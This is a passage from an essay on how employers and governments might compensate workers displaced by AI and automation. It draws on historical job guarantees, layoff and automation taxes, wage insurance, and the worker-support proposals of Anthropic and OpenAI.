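The employers never had to pay under that guarantee, because trade grew and the Vietnam War brought more cargo. They saved several times what the agreement cost them. In 1966 the two sides renewed the agreement without the guarantee, raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and divided the unused money among the fully registered men. Then containers spread, and work that dockers had done on the pier moved to warehouses inland. The union struck for more than four months in 1971 and 1972 and won a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, a version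 of which still exists.

In New York a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, agreed to cut work gangs from 20 men to 17. Its members received a guaranteed annual income from 1966. At first, men who had worked at least 700 hours the year before were guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay. The next contract raised this to 2,080 hours, the equivalent of a full-time job, which came to about $9,600 at the 1971 wage of $4.60 an hour.

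The guarantee made dock jobs more attractive, so in 1966 the authorities closed the register of longshoremen to most newcomers. New York's dockers then had far fewer hours of work than the guarantee covered. Employers paid for the idle hours through a charge on cargo, which made the port more expensive than its rivals and encouraged shippers to go elsewhere. The cost fell only as men retired or accepted buyouts. The same union's 2025 contract restricts the use of machines.

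### Typesetters with jobs for life

A Linotype operator could set about 14 lines of newspaper type a minute, and by the 1970s a computer could set about 1,000. In 1974 the New York typographers' union, led by Bertram Powers, signed an 11-year contract with *The New York Times* and the *Daily News*. It let the publishers automate as they liked and guaranteed about 1,800 printers a job for life.

The *Times* printed its last edition from hot metal in July 1978, and many of its typesetters kept working by learning to paste up pages that the computer had set. That work eventually disappeared too, but slowly enough for retirement and buyouts to reduce their number.

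The *Daily News* went bankrupt in 1991 with more than 150 guaranteed printers still on its books. Mortimer Zuckerman, who wanted to buy the paper, refused to take on the guarantees. A federal appeals court let the company cancel the contract in 1992, holding that the union had rejected Zuckerman's alternative offer without good cause. Printers who had accepted a promise "for life" instead of cash in 1974 lost it in the bankruptcy and became creditors of the failed newspaper.

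### Railway mergers

American railway workers have protection that doesn't depend on one company's goodwill. In 1936, railways and unions agreed on payments to people who lost work through mergers, and in 1940 Congress made protection a condition of mergers. The current terms are called the New York Dock conditions, after a 1979 case about a small Brooklyn railway.

A railway worker who loses his job because of a merger receives his average monthly pay from the previous year for up to six years, or for as long as he had worked there if that is shorter. Someone who keeps a job at lower pay receives the difference. The railway can deduct unemployment benefits and anything the worker earns elsewhere, and it can stop paying if he refuses a comparable job that doesn't require him to move house. A worker who loses his job can choose a lump sum instead.

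Suppose these rules covered the claims handler, and after six months she found a job at 3,000 a month. The insurer would pay her 4,000 a month for six months and 1,000 a month for the next 66, a total of 90,000. Over the same six years it would save 201,600 by using the program. If she never worked again, it would owe her 288,000, more than it saved.

The rules have lasted because every railway that wants to merge must accept them, so none can undercut the others by refusing. The protection they give workers also expires. But the rules cover mergers, so a railway worker who loses his job to technology alone can't use them.

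### The General Motors jobs bank

General Motors (GM) and the United Auto Workers created the jobs bank in 1984 for employees displaced by technology, outsourcing or more efficient methods. The company expected to find them other work as older employees retired. Until then, they received full pay and could train, do community work or fill in for absent colleagues. GM limited its spending to $1 billion over six years.

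The 1990 contract also covered workers who had been laid off for 36 weeks because cars weren't selling. This changed the nature of the promise, because a new machine produces savings that can pay the person it displaces, while a fall in sales produces none. GM's share of the US market dropped from about 44% in 1984 to 22% in 2008, and the other work never appeared.

By 2006 about 7,500 people were in GM's jobs bank, each costing more than $100,000 a year in pay and benefits. Some volunteered in schools, but others sat in a room doing crosswords until their shift ended. The total of at least $750 million a year was well under a tenth of the $10 billion or more that GM lost in 2005, so ending the jobs bank earlier would not have saved the company. But GM could not defend it to taxpayers when it asked for a government rescue in late 2008. The union agreed to give it up, and GM closed it in February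 2009, with about 1,600 people still in it, four months before filing for bankruptcy.

### Why some promises lasted

| Arrangement | What it promised | Who could claim | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific docks, 1960 | Early retirement money and 35 hours' pay a week | Fully registered dockers | Renewed in 1966; new guarantee in 1972 |
| New York docks, 1966 | Up to 2,080 hours' pay a year | Dockers on a closed register | Shrank through retirement and buyouts |
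| New York typesetters, 1974 | A job for life | About 1,800 named printers | Shrank at the *Times*; cancelled at the *Daily News* |
| Railway mergers, 1979 terms | Former pay for up to six years | Workers harmed by a merger | Still in force |
| GM, 1984 | Full pay until other work appeared | Displaced employees, later also those laid off in slumps | Closed in 2009 |

In every case, the union could have made change slow or expensive, which the claims handlers cannot do. In every case, too, the employer expected to save far more than it paid, and the agreement defined who could claim.

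Employers made the promises for those advantages, but some promises survived because they covered a limited group or a limited time. The Pacific employers and the *Times* could let an ageing group retire while the business carried on, and railways pay for six years at most. GM, by contrast, kept admitting people to its programme as its income fell. Dockworkers were also better protected because an association of many employers raised the money, whereas the printers at the *Daily News* depended on one firm.

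An employer making such a promise today should therefore name the people it covers, limit it to jobs lost to the technology, and set the money aside while the savings are coming in. The insurer could afford a modest version for a 62-year-old claims handler. Half pay until 65 would cost it 72,000 out of the 100,800 it would save over those three years.

### Buying consent and sharing the gain

Bridges offered employers the dockers' cooperation in return for payments after the work had gone, rather than arguing that employers owed dockers a living. The employers accepted. On this view, both sides gain, because employers can bring in machines without a strike and workers don't bear the whole cost.

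Office workers usually can't stop their employer from using a program, but they can hide how much time it saves them. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use its models and heard of few layoffs but less hiring. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) reports that, among uses of AI with a clear gain, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees, while only 1% gave them more rest. One executive found that staff wouldn't admit AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

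These companies are Anthropic's customers and may not be typical, but the dog walkers are behaving sensibly. A claims handler who shows her manager that a program can handle half her files may lose her job. If the insurer has promised her a share of whatever it saves, she has a reason to tell her manager. Such a promise can therefore be useful to an employer even if its workers have no union.

Consent is a poor guide to what is fair, however, because people who can cause more trouble can demand more money for theirs. The argument from fair shares is that those who helped produce the gain should receive part of it. The insurer may have trained its program on thousands of files that the claims handler wrote, including her notes on which claims looked suspicious. The insurer can reply that it paid for those files when she wrote them. But she agreed to her pay for handling claims without knowing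 that her work would also train her replacement. That supports giving her part of the saving, but not a salary for life, since the software's makers, the insurer's shareholders and its other staff contributed as well.

### Waste and resentment

Paying people not to work can waste the work they could do elsewhere. Under the railway rules, the claims handler would receive 4,000 a month whether she took a job at 3,000 or stayed at home, so for six years she would gain nothing by working. The insurer could let her keep half of what she earned. She would then have 5,500 a month if she took the job, but the insurer would be paying her 2,500 instead of 1,000, and the extra 1,500 would be wasted if she would have taken the job anyway. A fixed sum that doesn't depend on her earnings avoids the problem, and is essentially severance pay in instalments.

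Paying someone to do work of some value also costs an employer less than paying her to do nothing. Suppose the insurer pays her 4,000 a month and has a job visiting elderly policyholders after a flood, which is worth 2,500 a month to it. Employing her to make the visits has a net cost of 1,500 a month, compared with 4,000 if she stays at home on full pay.

People outside the agreement have reason to resent it. On the Pacific docks, a second class of dockers, called B men, did the same work but weren't covered by the 1960 guarantee. Because they were the first to go short of work, employers could more easily keep their promise to the others. Workers at GM's suppliers also lost their jobs because of GM's cuts, but they had no jobs bank. At the insurer, a lifetime salary for six claims handlers would leave out the agency worker at the next desk and the graduates the company no longer hires.

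Employers can afford these promises only because the list of recipients is closed, so the unfairness is hard to remove. They can reduce it by choosing recipients according to who loses out rather than who has a union card or a permanent contract. This choice matters more as the benefit grows, because many people who would accept a colleague getting six months' pay would resent thirty years of it.

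### Whether pay without work respects a person

The business ethicist Tae Wan Kim and his colleague Alan Scheller-Wolf argued in 2019 that companies that automate may owe people more than income. Falk (2020), in *Meaning of Life and Purpose of Business Analyzed in Study*, summarises their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. For many people, a job is the main way to contribute to something worthwhile. It also gives them company, pride and a place in society.
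2. If automation removes jobs on a large scale, many will lose this even if they receive a basic income.
3. Neither a duty to shareholders nor stakeholder theory tells managers to care, since people without work may no longer have a stake in the firm.
4. Companies therefore need to rethink their purpose, or they will help to cause a moral crisis.

Kim's father had a crisis of this kind when he retired, although he had enough to live on. "Money alone doesn't give life meaning," Kim said.

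The second step is the most open to doubt. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?*, Danaher (2017) argues that there are good reasons to welcome a life without work, though he worries that technology could also take over the activities people would turn to instead. In an essay from June 2026, Amodei points out that people still devote their lives to chess although machines play it better. Plenty of jobs also offer little pride or company, and a claims handler who has been shouted at for 12 years might be glad to stop.

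But someone who loses her job while her friends keep theirs is in a different position from someone in a society where few people work. She has nobody to spend weekdays with, and others may think less of her. Kim and Scheller-Wolf's argument is therefore more useful for today's dismissals than for the distant future they had in mind.

Their remedy is less convincing. They propose that companies sponsor an "agora", named after the public square in ancient Greek cities, where people without jobs would discuss how the company could serve the common good. People would compete for membership, and companies could reward active members with branded clothing or a few shares. Companies would gain loyal fans, but it is hard to see why a former claims handler would want to join her old employer's agora. Competition for places would also shut out some of the people who most need something to do.

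The precedents suggest a simpler approach, which is to pay people without making them turn up. Autoworkers in the jobs bank had to sit through a shift, and New York dockers had to report to a hiring centre to qualify for their guarantee. Pacific dockers who retired at 62 were also paid without working, but they were free to build a life around something else. Sony's "chasing-out rooms" were worse than the jobs bank or the hiring centre, if critics were right about their purpose.

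An employer that keeps paying someone whose work it no longer needs should let her stop coming to work and take another job. If it has real work for her, such as training new claims handlers to recognise fraud, it can offer her that too. It should not invent tasks to make the payment look earned.

### A shorter week at full pay

Shorter hours avoid most of these difficulties, because everyone keeps some useful work. In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI suggested that governments encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. According to NDTV's *OpenAI proposes a four-day work week to share AI productivity gains*, output and service would have to stay at the same level during the trial. If they did, the hours saved would become a permanently shorter week, paid leave that staff could save up, or both. *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*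 (Angelo, 2026) dates the paper to 6 April. OpenAI's introductory page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the paper's ideas "early and exploratory".

Before the program, the claims department cost 40,000 a month. The program leaves 160 hours of work a week there, enough for four people at 40 hours each. The next table shows what happens if more people share those hours on full pay.

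| People kept | Hours each per week | Monthly cost, including the program | Insurer's monthly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 23,200 | 16,800 |
| 5 | 32 | 27,200 | 12,800 |
| 8 | 20 | 39,200 | 800 |
| 10 | 16 | 47,200 | −7,200 |

OpenAI's 32-hour week would save only one of the six jobs. Even if the program took over only a fifth of the work, the insurer's wage bill and output would stay the same, so it would have to pay for the program out of some other gain. A 20-hour week would save four jobs but use up nearly all the savings. A rival that kept four full-time claims handlers could do the same work for 16,000 a month less, so an insurer in a competitive market couldn't keep the 20-hour week for long.

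Trials suggest that modest cuts in hours can work. A 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* followed nearly 2,900 employees at 141 organisations that moved to a four-day week without cutting pay. Burnout fell and job satisfaction rose, compared with staff at 12 companies that made no change. But the organisations had volunteered, and most had reorganised their work beforehand to cut pointless meetings and other wasted time. The study is therefore little evidence of what would happen in a department that has lost more than half its work.

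### Shares for staff

Giving workers shares would let them gain from automation as owners. In its October study, Anthropic called it "difficult to imagine" a version of AI adoption that helps workers unless they have a financial stake in its success, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026). The sociologist Julián Posada objected that the study took the viewpoint of a company that wants to sell shares. That is a reason to be wary of Anthropic's support for worker ownership, though the idea is much older than the company.

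Shares have one advantage over a promised salary because they can rise in value just when a worker loses her job, without any renegotiation. An employee who held a year's pay in Block shares when the company announced its layoffs would have gained about a fifth of a year's pay, on top of severance.

Employees' shares can be worth enormous sums if their company grows fast enough. Fortune (2026) reported that when the rocket company SpaceX went public at a value of $1.77 trillion, thousands of current and former employees became millionaires, including welders. Staff at an ordinary insurer would get much less. If the insurer were worth 20 billion and gave 5% of its shares to its 50,000 staff, each would get shares worth 20,000, about a third of what the claims handler can expect to lose. If she kept the shares and they paid a 4% dividend, she would receive 800 a year.

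With shares, she could also lose her savings and her job at the same time, as many Enron employees did when the energy company collapsed in 2001. And if competition forces the insurer to pass its savings from automation on to customers, its shares may hardly rise. For most workers, then, shares are a reasonable addition to severance but shouldn't replace it. The insurer should grant them while she still works there and let her sell them whenever she likes, so she can invest the money in other companies before anything goes wrong.

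## Dividing the cost between the employer and society

When competition makes the insurer pass its savings on to policyholders, they gain from the claims handler's replacement without paying her anything, while taxpayers who had no say in the decision fund her unemployment benefits. Severance and shares can't correct either problem, because they are arrangements between her and one employer. Someone has to decide how much the insurer, its whole industry and taxpayers should each pay.

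### Whether the winners should compensate the losers

The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill thought machinery usually benefited workers as a class in the end, but in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) he pointed out that it almost always puts some of them out of work. He thought legislators could have no more legitimate concern than people "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity". He also thought legislators should slow the spread of machinery if it became fast enough to reduce the funds that supported workers generally. Mill gave these tasks to the state, which makes sense if the winners include every customer and people not yet born. An employer can't bill them all, but a government can tax customers and, by borrowing, leave part of the cost to future generations.

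In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test under which a change makes society better off if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. Replacing the claims handler passes easily, since the insurer could cover her loss of 62,000 from less than two years' savings. But the test doesn't require the insurer to pay her. Kaldor thought that whether the losers should get anything was a political question.

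The economist Amartya Sen objected that the test is either unnecessary or unconvincing. If the winners do pay, nobody loses, and the change is clearly good without the test. If they don't, it doesn't help the claims handler that they could have. Hicks defended the test by arguing that most people would come out ahead over a long series of such changes. That is plausible for small losses, but to make up for hers over 20 years, she would need to gain about 4,700 a year, a tenth of her old salary, from other people's automation.

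Parr (2022), in *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, treats losing a job to a machine as a risk that people can insure against through public policy, and asks what cover they would want, given their ambitions and attitudes to risk. The approach draws partly on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked what insurance people would buy if they all faced the same odds. Private insurers rarely sell cover for such job losses, partly because the people most likely to need it would be the first to sign up. A government avoids that problem by making everyone join.

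Parr concludes that governments should offer retraining and create new opportunities for employment as well as paying benefits. Parr doesn't assume that a job is good for people, because some would rather have free time or look after relatives, and thinks governments shouldn't take sides on how to live. Parr also intends the argument to give clearer advice than John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible. That principle doesn't specify how to weigh the positions that courses lead to against the income that benefits provide, so it is little help to a government choosing between funding courses and raising benefits.

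Parr's argument relies on hypothetical choices, but the payments would be real, unlike the hypothetical compensation in Kaldor's. The harder problem is finding out what people would choose. Someone who had read the mixed evidence on long courses, for example, might choose cash over a course.

### Whether technology should earn a worker more help

There are two good reasons to treat the claims handler differently from someone who loses her job in a recession. The claims handler's dismissal produces a saving that can pay for compensation, whereas a fall in sales does not. Workers who expect a share of the gain also have less reason to resist new technology, as the Pacific dockers showed.

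But those reasons concern who can afford to pay and don't show that she needs more. A woman on the same salary who is displaced in a recession can expect to lose about 158,000, more than twice as much. A claims handler at a rival insurer might also lose her job because of technology, if the rival never bought the program and its customers left for cheaper policies. Her employer would have no saving to share. Parr doesn't assume that technological unemployment is morally special and would welcome applying the same conclusions to other kinds of unemployment.

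A benefit only for workers who lose their jobs to technology would also require officials to establish the cause of each dismissal. Trade Adjustment Assistance required this for jobs lost to imports, and workers with similar cases got different decisions depending on the investigator. Public help should therefore depend on how much someone has lost, whatever the reason. The cause matters more when the government decides whether to charge the employer.

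### A tax on each dismissal

A layoff tax is a charge on the employer for each dismissal, meant to cover what the dismissal costs others. The best-known case for it is Blanchard and Tirole (2006), in *The joint design of unemployment insurance and employment protection. A first pass*, which grew out of advice on reforming French employment law. In their basic model, the state pays a dismissed worker a benefit μ, large enough that she is as well off as she was in the job. Her employer keeps her if

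y ≥ w + τ − f

Here y is what her work is worth to the employer, w is her wage, τ is a payroll tax on people it keeps, and f is a layoff tax on people it dismisses. Suppose the claims handler earns 4,000 a month, her time is worth 1,000 a month to her if she has no job, and the benefit is 3,000. If her work is worth 2,500, an employer that pays no taxes will dismiss her because she costs more than she produces. Society then loses work worth 2,500 and gains only the 1,000 that her time is worth to her. With a layoff tax of 3,000, keeping her costs the employer 1,500 and dismissing her costs 3,000, so she stays. If her work were worth only 500, the employer would still dismiss her, and it should, because her time would be worth more to her than her work is to the employer.

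Employers make the right decision about every dismissal only if the layoff tax minus the payroll tax equals the unemployment benefit (f − τ = μ). Because the state must also balance its budget, the layoff tax has to equal the benefit and the payroll tax has to be zero. European countries instead finance unemployment benefits through payroll taxes. Blanchard and Tirole point out that this encourages dismissals in two ways, because an employer that dismisses people doesn't pay for their benefits and one that keeps them pays more tax. American states partly avoid this by charging higher contributions to employers whose former staff claim more benefits.

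Once a program can do the claims handler's work for 1,200 a month, her work is worth at most that much to the insurer. Replacing her is therefore efficient if she soon finds almost any other job. A layoff tax mostly prevents the replacements that save employers the least money. If she claimed benefits of 40% of her pay for six months, a matching tax would be 9,600. The insurer would save that much within three and a half months, so it would still replace her. But if the program cost 3,900 a month and saved only 100, the tax would equal eight years' savings and she would keep her job.

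The basic model leaves out a good deal, and most of the complications Blanchard and Tirole add point towards a lower tax.

| Complication | Best layoff tax | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a job hurts in ways money doesn't cover | Above the benefit | Fewer people should go through it |
| Some employers have little cash | Below the benefit | They can't pay the full amount |
| Workers bargain over pay after they are hired | Below the benefit | The tax strengthens their position and raises wages |
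| The state can't tell weak firms from strong ones | Below the benefit | Weak firms dismiss more people and would pay most |
| The state can't tell which workers are riskier to hire | Below the benefit | Employers would avoid them |

In the first case the tax should be μ + B/U′(w), where B is the harm that money doesn't cover and U′(w) is how much an extra unit of money matters to someone earning wage w. The two economists don't recommend a rate, but they suspect this harm is large, and the higher death rates among displaced men support that view. The economists also cite evidence that most layoffs happen at financially healthy firms, which suggests charging small businesses a lower rate and large insurers the full tax.

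In the basic model, employers could achieve the same result by paying severance, which insures the worker and makes the employer take the cost of a dismissal into account. When the right tax differs from the benefit, severance can't achieve both aims, because the worker receives exactly what the employer pays. Blanchard and Tirole also criticise individual unemployment accounts, which employers or workers pay into each month. By their reasoning, Austria's severance fund protects workers if an employer fails but doesn't discourage dismissals, since the employer contributes the same amount whether or not it dismisses anyone.

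They would also have judges spend less time deciding, as the court in Las Palmas did, whether a dismissal makes economic sense, because an employer that pays the full cost is better placed to decide. An employer may avoid the tax by making a worker miserable until she resigns, so a government with a high layoff tax would need to treat such resignations as dismissals.

### Workers who can't wait and a tax code that favours software

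Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, give another reason for slowing automation. Suppose the claims handler spends six months out of work and then earns 3,000 a month. She would like to borrow against her later wages to pay her mortgage, but banks seldom lend to people without a job, so money is worth more to her this year than it will be in three years.

The insurer's shareholders are under no such pressure, and it decides how fast to automate based on how long they are willing to wait for returns. The workers' losses come first, and much of the economy's gain comes only after displaced workers have moved into other useful work. Firms therefore automate faster than is efficient, even by the standard of a government that doesn't care about inequality. Beraja and Zorzi would tax automation while people are changing jobs, but not in the long run.

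In Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 estimates, slowing automation was worth about as much as a 4% rise in consumption, or 6% if the government also wanted to help the worse off. Giving each worker in an automated occupation $10,000 achieved less because it did little to ease borrowing problems in later years. In the journal version, they still find that automation is too fast, but in the abstract they claim only "meaningful welfare gains". The Austrian severance results support one part of the argument, since workers who got two months' pay could afford to search for longer, but the size of the gain depends much more on the model.

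Governments may be speeding up automation without meaning to. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, but software and equipment at only about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. The paper calculated that the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and that moving to them would raise employment by 4% and reduce the range of tasks that firms automate by about the same percentage.

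If Congress left those taxes alone, Acemoglu and colleagues would add an automation tax of about 10%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that, and employment would rise by 1.1%. The tax is aimed at machines that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace, such as a self-checkout that saves a shop a few cents per customer. It wouldn't protect the claims handler, because automating her work cuts its cost by 70%.

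### Protection that deters hiring

Charging employers for dismissals makes hiring riskier, because an employer might later have to pay to dismiss any new employee. Protecting existing jobs may therefore make it harder for job seekers to find work. Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2006), in *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, tested this using American court rulings that weakened employment at will, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. State courts adopted the new rules at different times, so they could compare states before and after each ruling.

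One of the rules is close to the implicit contract. It lets courts hold that an employer has tacitly promised to dismiss people only for good cause. In a 1980 Michigan case, a dismissed worker won by citing his employer's personnel handbook. A California court went further the next year and considered length of service, promotions and normal industry practice.

The implied-contract rule reduced employment by 0.8% to 1.7%, although Autor and colleagues had expected to find no effect. If 60 in every 100 adults would otherwise have had jobs, that is a loss of about half a job to one job. Women, younger workers and the less educated lost most at first. After four to seven years the losses had shifted to older and better-educated workers, who are the most likely to sue. Wages didn't fall, so workers weren't paying for the protection through lower pay. Two narrower rules, which forbid dismissals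 that break public policy or cheat someone out of an earned benefit, had no reliable effect.

One earlier study found losses several times larger, which Autor and colleagues attribute to employment trends that began long before the rulings. Another found none, partly because it often dated the new rules from a later case than the one that introduced them. Other research found that employers used more agency workers after their state adopted the implied-contract rule. That is a concern for anyone who wants to protect the claims handler, because agency workers doing the same job already have no severance.

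These rulings are only indirect evidence about a layoff tax. Economic necessity normally counts as good cause, so an American insurer could still replace her under even the strictest ruling. The rulings left employers uncertain, since nobody could predict which handbook or friendly remark a court would treat as a promise. An employer can budget for a fixed charge of 9,600, which should deter less hiring than a lawsuit of unknown size. The Italian evidence on starting wages still suggests that new recruits would pay part of the charge through lower wages.

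### Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's automation tax

The model in *The AI Layoff Trap* gives a reason for taxing automation that has nothing to do with fairness to workers. A firm that replaces people keeps the whole saving, but the customers it impoverishes also bought from its rivals. To see how much this could matter, take five firms and measure everything as a share of the wage:

- AI costs 0.3, so automating a task saves s = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
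- Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay and would have spent half of the rest in the industry, so each automated task costs the industry ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 in sales.
- The friction k, which measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate, is 1.

Each firm bears a fifth of the lost sales, or 0.07, and automates 0.7 − 0.07 = 63% of its tasks. If one owner held all five firms, that owner would bear the whole loss and automate only 0.7 − 0.35 = 35%. The next table shows the change in one firm's profit under each choice, compared with no firm automating, as a percentage of its original wage bill.

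| This firm automates | The other four automate 35% | The other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | +6.1 | −1.7 |
| 63% | +10.0 | +2.2 |

A firm earns more by automating 63%, whatever the others do. All five firms therefore do so, and each earns 2.2 instead of the 6.1 it would earn if they all held back. An agreement to hold back would collapse because every firm would gain by breaking it.

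The remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the harm it does to rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.35 × 4/5 = 0.28 of the wage. Each firm then automates 0.7 − 0.28 − 0.07 = 35% of its tasks. For the claims handler's job, the tax would be 1,120 a month for as long as the program did her work, which over time would add up to far more than a single layoff tax of 9,600.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the other popular remedies don't have this effect. A tax on profits takes the same share of a firm's profit whatever it automates, so the firm's best choice doesn't change. A basic income raises everyone's spending without making any task more expensive to automate. Retraining, severance and shares for workers give displaced people more to spend, which narrows the gap but normally doesn't close it.

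Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also argue that automating less would benefit owners as well as workers. A tax would benefit owners only if firms got the revenue back, and they think it would be more natural to spend it on displaced workers. If each displaced worker received the tax paid on her job, she would spend more, and a tax of 0.20 would be enough. Firms would then automate 45% of their tasks, but each would gain 1.1% of its wage bill, half of what it earns without any tax, so owners would have good reason to oppose this tax.

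The size of the tax depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Each firm automates | Best for all firms | Tax, share of wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 63% | 35% | 28% |
| Two firms instead of five | 53% | 35% | 18% |
| Workers spend 5% of their income in the industry | 69% | 67% | 3% |
| Displaced workers recover 90% of their pay | 69% | 65% | 4% |

Hardly anyone spends half their income on one industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that considering only one industry understates the problem, because the claims handler also cuts back at shops and restaurants. Their reply is fair for the third row, where most of the harm falls on firms outside the model.

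The last row is harder to answer. The claims handler can expect to lose about a tenth of her remaining lifetime pay, so her recovery rate is about 90%. At that rate, the tax couldn't exceed about 10% of the wage, even if people spent all their earnings on the industry's products and the number of firms were enormous. A recovery rate of 30% would make sense if AI took most of the jobs that displaced workers might move to, which hasn't happened yet. If their new jobs paid more than the old ones, firms would instead automate too little.

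The basic model also leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices, though it counts the sellers' lost revenue. Every firm produces as much after automating as before, so when spending falls, prices fall and buyers get the same goods for less. A central bank can replace some of the lost spending by cutting interest rates. These are good reasons not to adopt a 28% tax on the basis of this argument, though it might be worth preparing a smaller one.

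A tax office would also have to count automated tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchasing records and compulsory reports, but New York's experience with a single question about AI is discouraging. It is unclear whether an insurer that has used spreadsheets since 1990 would owe anything for them. A country that introduced such a tax alone might also push the work abroad.

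### A simulated ban on dismissals

A legislature could forbid employers to dismiss people because software is cheaper. Fofanah (2026) simulated something similar in *Displacement Is Endogenous*. The simulated market had 300 people and 25 firms, and each firm started with eight jobs. AI systems also applied for jobs, at 70% of the human wage. A firm replaced a person if the saving over 12 periods was larger than the cost of firing them.

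In Fofanah's simulation, 12.2 fewer people on average had jobs after AI arrived. Raising the cost of firing someone from 2 to 8 times one period's wage stopped dismissals altogether and saved 7.2 of those jobs. The other 5.0 still disappeared because AI systems filled vacancies that would otherwise have gone to people. At the lower firing cost, firms dismissed an average of 21.5 people per run, and 17.6 of them had work again by the end. Dismissals still reduced employment by more than the 3.9 people left without work, because dismissed workers competed with everyone else for the same openings while they searched.

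| Situation | Fewer people in work | Through dismissals | Through reduced hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at 70% of the wage | 12.2 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Same price, but lower prices attract fewer extra sales | 21.6 | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| AI costs as much as a person | 27.7 | 0 | 27.7 |

Surprisingly, the last row shows expensive AI as a greater threat to workers than cheap AI. In the simulation, cheap AI leads firms to expand and create jobs that people can also win, while AI at full price takes existing vacancies without that growth. The result hardly changes when each AI system sends one application per period instead of five, which Fofanah attributes to the systems' other advantages: employers don't wrongly screen them out, they have no minimum acceptable wage, and they keep applying in every period. A real insurer, though, compares a program with a person before it advertises a job, and has little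 reason to buy a program that costs the same. The simulation also holds wages fixed, and Fofanah warns that its numbers don't describe any real market.

The first row is more useful, because payroll records in the United States show a similar pattern. Employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen mainly through reduced hiring, which a ban on dismissals doesn't affect. A firing cost of 8 wouldn't have protected the claims handler's job either. A program that costs 30% of the wage saves 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so under the simulation's rule the insurer would pay the firing cost and replace her.

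### Wage insurance

The American version of wage insurance was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. It paid half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Workers had to be 50 or older and earn no more than $50,000 a year in the new job.

If the claims handler were old enough to qualify and took a job at 3,000 a month, half the gap would be 500 a month. That comes to 12,000 over two years, but the limit would reduce it to 10,000, about a sixth of her expected loss. Unlike unemployment benefits, the payments would reward her for going back to work, and she would get nothing if she couldn't find a job.

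Anthropic includes wage insurance in its June 2026 policy framework and acknowledges that the evidence conflicts. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found favourable evidence in "Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers" (2024), which compared American workers on either side of the age limit for the insurance. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The government recovered the cost because it paid less in unemployment benefits and collected more income tax.

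Trials elsewhere did less well. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within about six months. It increased full-time employment only slightly and hardly reduced spending on unemployment benefits. Few people used a German scheme for older workers, and its evaluation results were also disappointing.

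The schemes differed enough to explain part of the disagreement. The Canadian offer excluded people who needed more than six months to find a job, who often have the most to lose. The American workers came from industries hurt by imports, where many could not expect to earn their old wage again and so had more reason to accept a lower one. The claims handler would be in much the same position if every insurer bought the program. A government could try the scheme for people her age and compare them with similar workers who don't qualify.

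### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Two companies that sell AI to employers have published plans for the workers it displaces. Anthropic's recommendations for the United States depend mainly on the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance, investment accounts for every adult, training grants, tax credits for employers that keep and redeploy staff |
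| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above past peaks | Income support for years, new taxes, possibly a basic income or a public fund that owns shares in AI |

At about 10%, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives that manage how fast firms displace workers, much as Mill suggested in 1848. It insists that the rules cover every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others.

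A trigger of 10% unemployment would come late. The US rate was 4% in November 2026, and in a labour force of about 170 million, a rise to 10% would put around ten million more people out of work. By then, most of the dismissals the rules might have slowed would already have happened. Unemployment could also reach 10% in an ordinary recession, when rules against automation would do little good. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income. A trigger based on hiring in the most exposed occupations would give earlier warning.

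OpenAI's paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which also proposed the 32-hour week, suggests higher taxes on corporate income and large capital gains, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly taxes on automated labour (Fortune, 2026). It suggests these because AI could shrink the tax base that funds Social Security and Medicaid, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026). OpenAI also wants safety nets that expand automatically and a national wealth fund that AI companies would help start (The Next Web, 2026).

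The worry about the tax base is sound. In the United States, the claims handler and her employer would together pay $7,344 a year in Social Security and Medicare taxes on a salary of $48,000. If the insurer kept its whole saving of $33,600 as profit, corporate tax at 21% would raise $7,056, but that money wouldn't go to Social Security. If competition forced the insurer to pass the saving on to policyholders, there would be no extra profit to tax. The government would also lose her income tax until she found another job.

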